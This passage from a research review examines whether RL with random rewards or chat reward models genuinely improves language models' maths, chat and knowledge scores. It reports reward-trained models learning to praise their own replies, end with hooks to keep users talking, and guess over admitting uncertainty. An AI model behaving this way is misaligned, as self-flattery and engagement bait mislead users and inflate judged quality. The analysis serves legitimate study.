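In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that memory is not the whole explanation. They took copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its original training and trained each one further on newly generated arithmetic problems. Before this further training, a copy from near the end of general pretraining solved 2.5% of the problems. Correct rewards raised its score by 79.5 percentage points on average, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. After general pretraining, OLMo-2's developers had switched to a smaller,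 more carefully chosen body of text. A copy saved shortly after the switch started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised its score by 26.8 points on average.

The effect varied widely between runs and between copies. Four of that copy's eight runs reached 59% or more, and the other four contributed little to the gain. Among the twelve copies saved after the switch, the average change from random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points.

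Mao and colleagues also trained two copies of the model, one from just before the switch and one from just after it, on the same answers and random rewards. When the earlier copy had written the answers, the later copy improved by 4.5 points on average and once reached 80%. The earlier copy improved by 0.6 points and never passed 9.5%. Since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what each copy could already do. In another test, they replaced the maths questions with random tokens. The model still improved in some runs if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem, but it hardly improved if the whole prompt was random.

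Training can therefore produce gains without any information about correctness, by drawing on an answer the model has stored, a useful habit or a half-developed skill. The researchers still disagree about the mechanism.

### What the chat model's maths score means

If random rewards can raise MATH-500 scores by 21 points, a 7.6-point rise from chat training doesn't prove that a reward model teaches mathematics. *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control for this reason. Yin and colleagues didn't run this control, so their results can't show how much of the gain depended on feedback about quality.

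Several details suggest that much of the math gain came from ability the model already had. Training on only 1,000 chat requests raised MATH-500 to 76.4, more than 60% of the gain from training on 5,000, while AlpacaEval kept climbing from 34.8 to 61.2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an even clearer case in Bhaskar and colleagues' results. Its MATH-500 score started at 45.2, dropped to 28.8 after the model imitated Gemini's answers, and rose to 50.6 after reinforcement learning on chat, so most of that rise restored ability that imitation had suppressed.

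Better formatting and memorised answers don't fully explain the gains, however. Yin and colleagues sorted the small model's errors on MATH-500 and found that faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% of answers to 20.0% after chat training, while correct answers in the wrong format never exceeded 1.8%. With only one or a few attempts per problem, the trained models also did better than the untrained one on the 2026 AIME, which took place after Qwen3's release. But with 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved 36.7% of that exam, the maths model 30.0% and the chat model 26.7%. The exam has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points, but the figures fit the idea that training made existing abilities more reliable without adding many new ones.

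The reward model had also learned partly from correctness checks. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how it was built, reports that annotators had to use a search engine when a comparison depended on facts. For code, they had a language model run it and verify the result. Replacing the checker with this reward model therefore did not remove correctness from training, because some of it had already entered through the labels. Yin and colleagues also tried two smaller reward models, with similar results on MATH-500 (78.6 and 80.0), but both had learned from the same preference data, so this doesn't test how much the checked labels mattered.

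These points make the result easier to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' worst-case theorem about the information that comparisons lose. If a base model needs little information to reveal its ability, losing some does little harm, and labels based on correctness checks restore part of it. The experiment also left little room for backtracking, a habit that Zhao and colleagues expected comparisons to discourage. Yin and colleagues trained models to answer without extended reasoning, and the models' typical MATH-500 solution was about 500 tokens long.

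The models were also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none worked as agents over many steps. A developer training a much larger model to reason for tens of thousands of tokens can't assume that training on chat requests would replace training with a maths checker, and Bhaskar and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it. Chat training raised the MATH-500 score of the Llama model that reasoned before answering by only 0.6 points, compared with 5.9 for maths training.

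### Do people agree that chat improved?

MATH-500 has an answer key, but the open-ended scores come from judges, which may share the reward model's preferences or give a policy's responses high scores for features that don't make them better.

Yin and colleagues used Qwen2-72B as their main judge and then repeated part of the test with Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen judge | AlpacaEval 2, Gemini judge | Arena-Hard, Qwen judge | Arena-Hard, Gemini judge |
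|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths with a checker | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web questions with a checker | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat with a reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

Gemini gave every model a much lower score, so the chat model's lead over the maths model on AlpacaEval shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0. The relative gap hardly changed, and the chat model still won more than twice as often as the maths model. The chat model's answers were longer, but length doesn't fully explain its lead either. Adjusting Arena-Hard for length and formatting lowered the chat model's score only from 79.4 to 77.0 and the maths model's from 64.2 to 62.8.

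Yin and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the answers, but Bhaskar and colleagues did, in a small blind test on 50 WildBench requests. The test compared their 8-billion-parameter model that reasoned before answering, a matching model that didn't, and Meta's much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. All three had been through preference training of some kind, so the test isn't evidence about checkers, but it is a rare chance to compare people with judges.

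People preferred the model that reasoned to the 70-billion-parameter model 60% of the time, in line with the automatic judges. But they also preferred the 70-billion-parameter model to the smaller model that didn't reason 60% of the time, whereas the judges had ranked the smaller model higher, with a WildBench score of 33.2 against 16.3. A 30 to 20 split could easily be chance, but it is still a reason not to treat a reward-trained model's benchmark score as a measure of how many people would like its answers.

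The reward also encouraged habits that readers may not value. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers in which the reasoning model praised its own work, for instance by calling its reply comprehensive, rose by about 22 percentage points, and the share ending with a hook to keep the user talking rose by 23 points.

### Effects on knowledge, instructions and confidence

Chat training did not improve every checkable skill. IFEval tests whether a model obeys simple instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on chat, after its imitation stage, its IFEval score fell from 72.3 to 57.1 if it reasoned first and from 70.8 to 61.2 if it didn't. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which can't easily detect whether an answer has followed such a rule. Pyatkin and colleagues had found the reverse, in which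 models obeyed constraints better but scored lower on AlpacaEval.

The effects on factual knowledge were mixed and depended on the reward model. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the reasoning version of their Llama model on PopQA, which asks about both famous and obscure subjects, and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected test of general knowledge.

| Reward model used in chat training | Average chat score | PopQA | MMLU-Redux |
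|---|---|---|---|
| No chat training | 11.5 | 30.5 | 61.1 |
| First-generation Skywork | 35.4 | 30.3 | 61.7 |
| Second-generation Skywork | 39.0 | 33.7 | 47.7 |
| ArmoRM | 14.8 | 32.6 | 54.6 |

The reward model that improved chat the most also lowered MMLU-Redux scores the most, though it slightly raised PopQA scores. It belongs to the same family as the one Yin and colleagues used, but in their results, scores on GPQA's science questions rose. The chat model and the maths model trained with a reward model both scored 49.0, against 43.4 for both the base model and the model trained on maths with a checker. That test has only 198 questions, however, and two runs of the same training differed by 4 points.

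Training with an unreliable checker can also damage other abilities. Gupta and Joshi report that when Cai and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a noisy checker and didn't correct for its errors, the model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that weren't part of the training, fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

Training can also make a model more confident without making it more accurate. In Chen and colleagues' runs with random rewards and the usual cap, Qwen2.5-Math-7B concentrated its probability on fewer and fewer answers, while its accuracy on harder training problems only fluctuated. A model could in principle become more repetitive in this way without adopting a more confident tone, and still admit when it doesn't know. But neither random rewards nor an ordinary pass/fail check encourages it to do so. If a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything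 else, "I don't know" always scores 0, while a guess sometimes scores 1.
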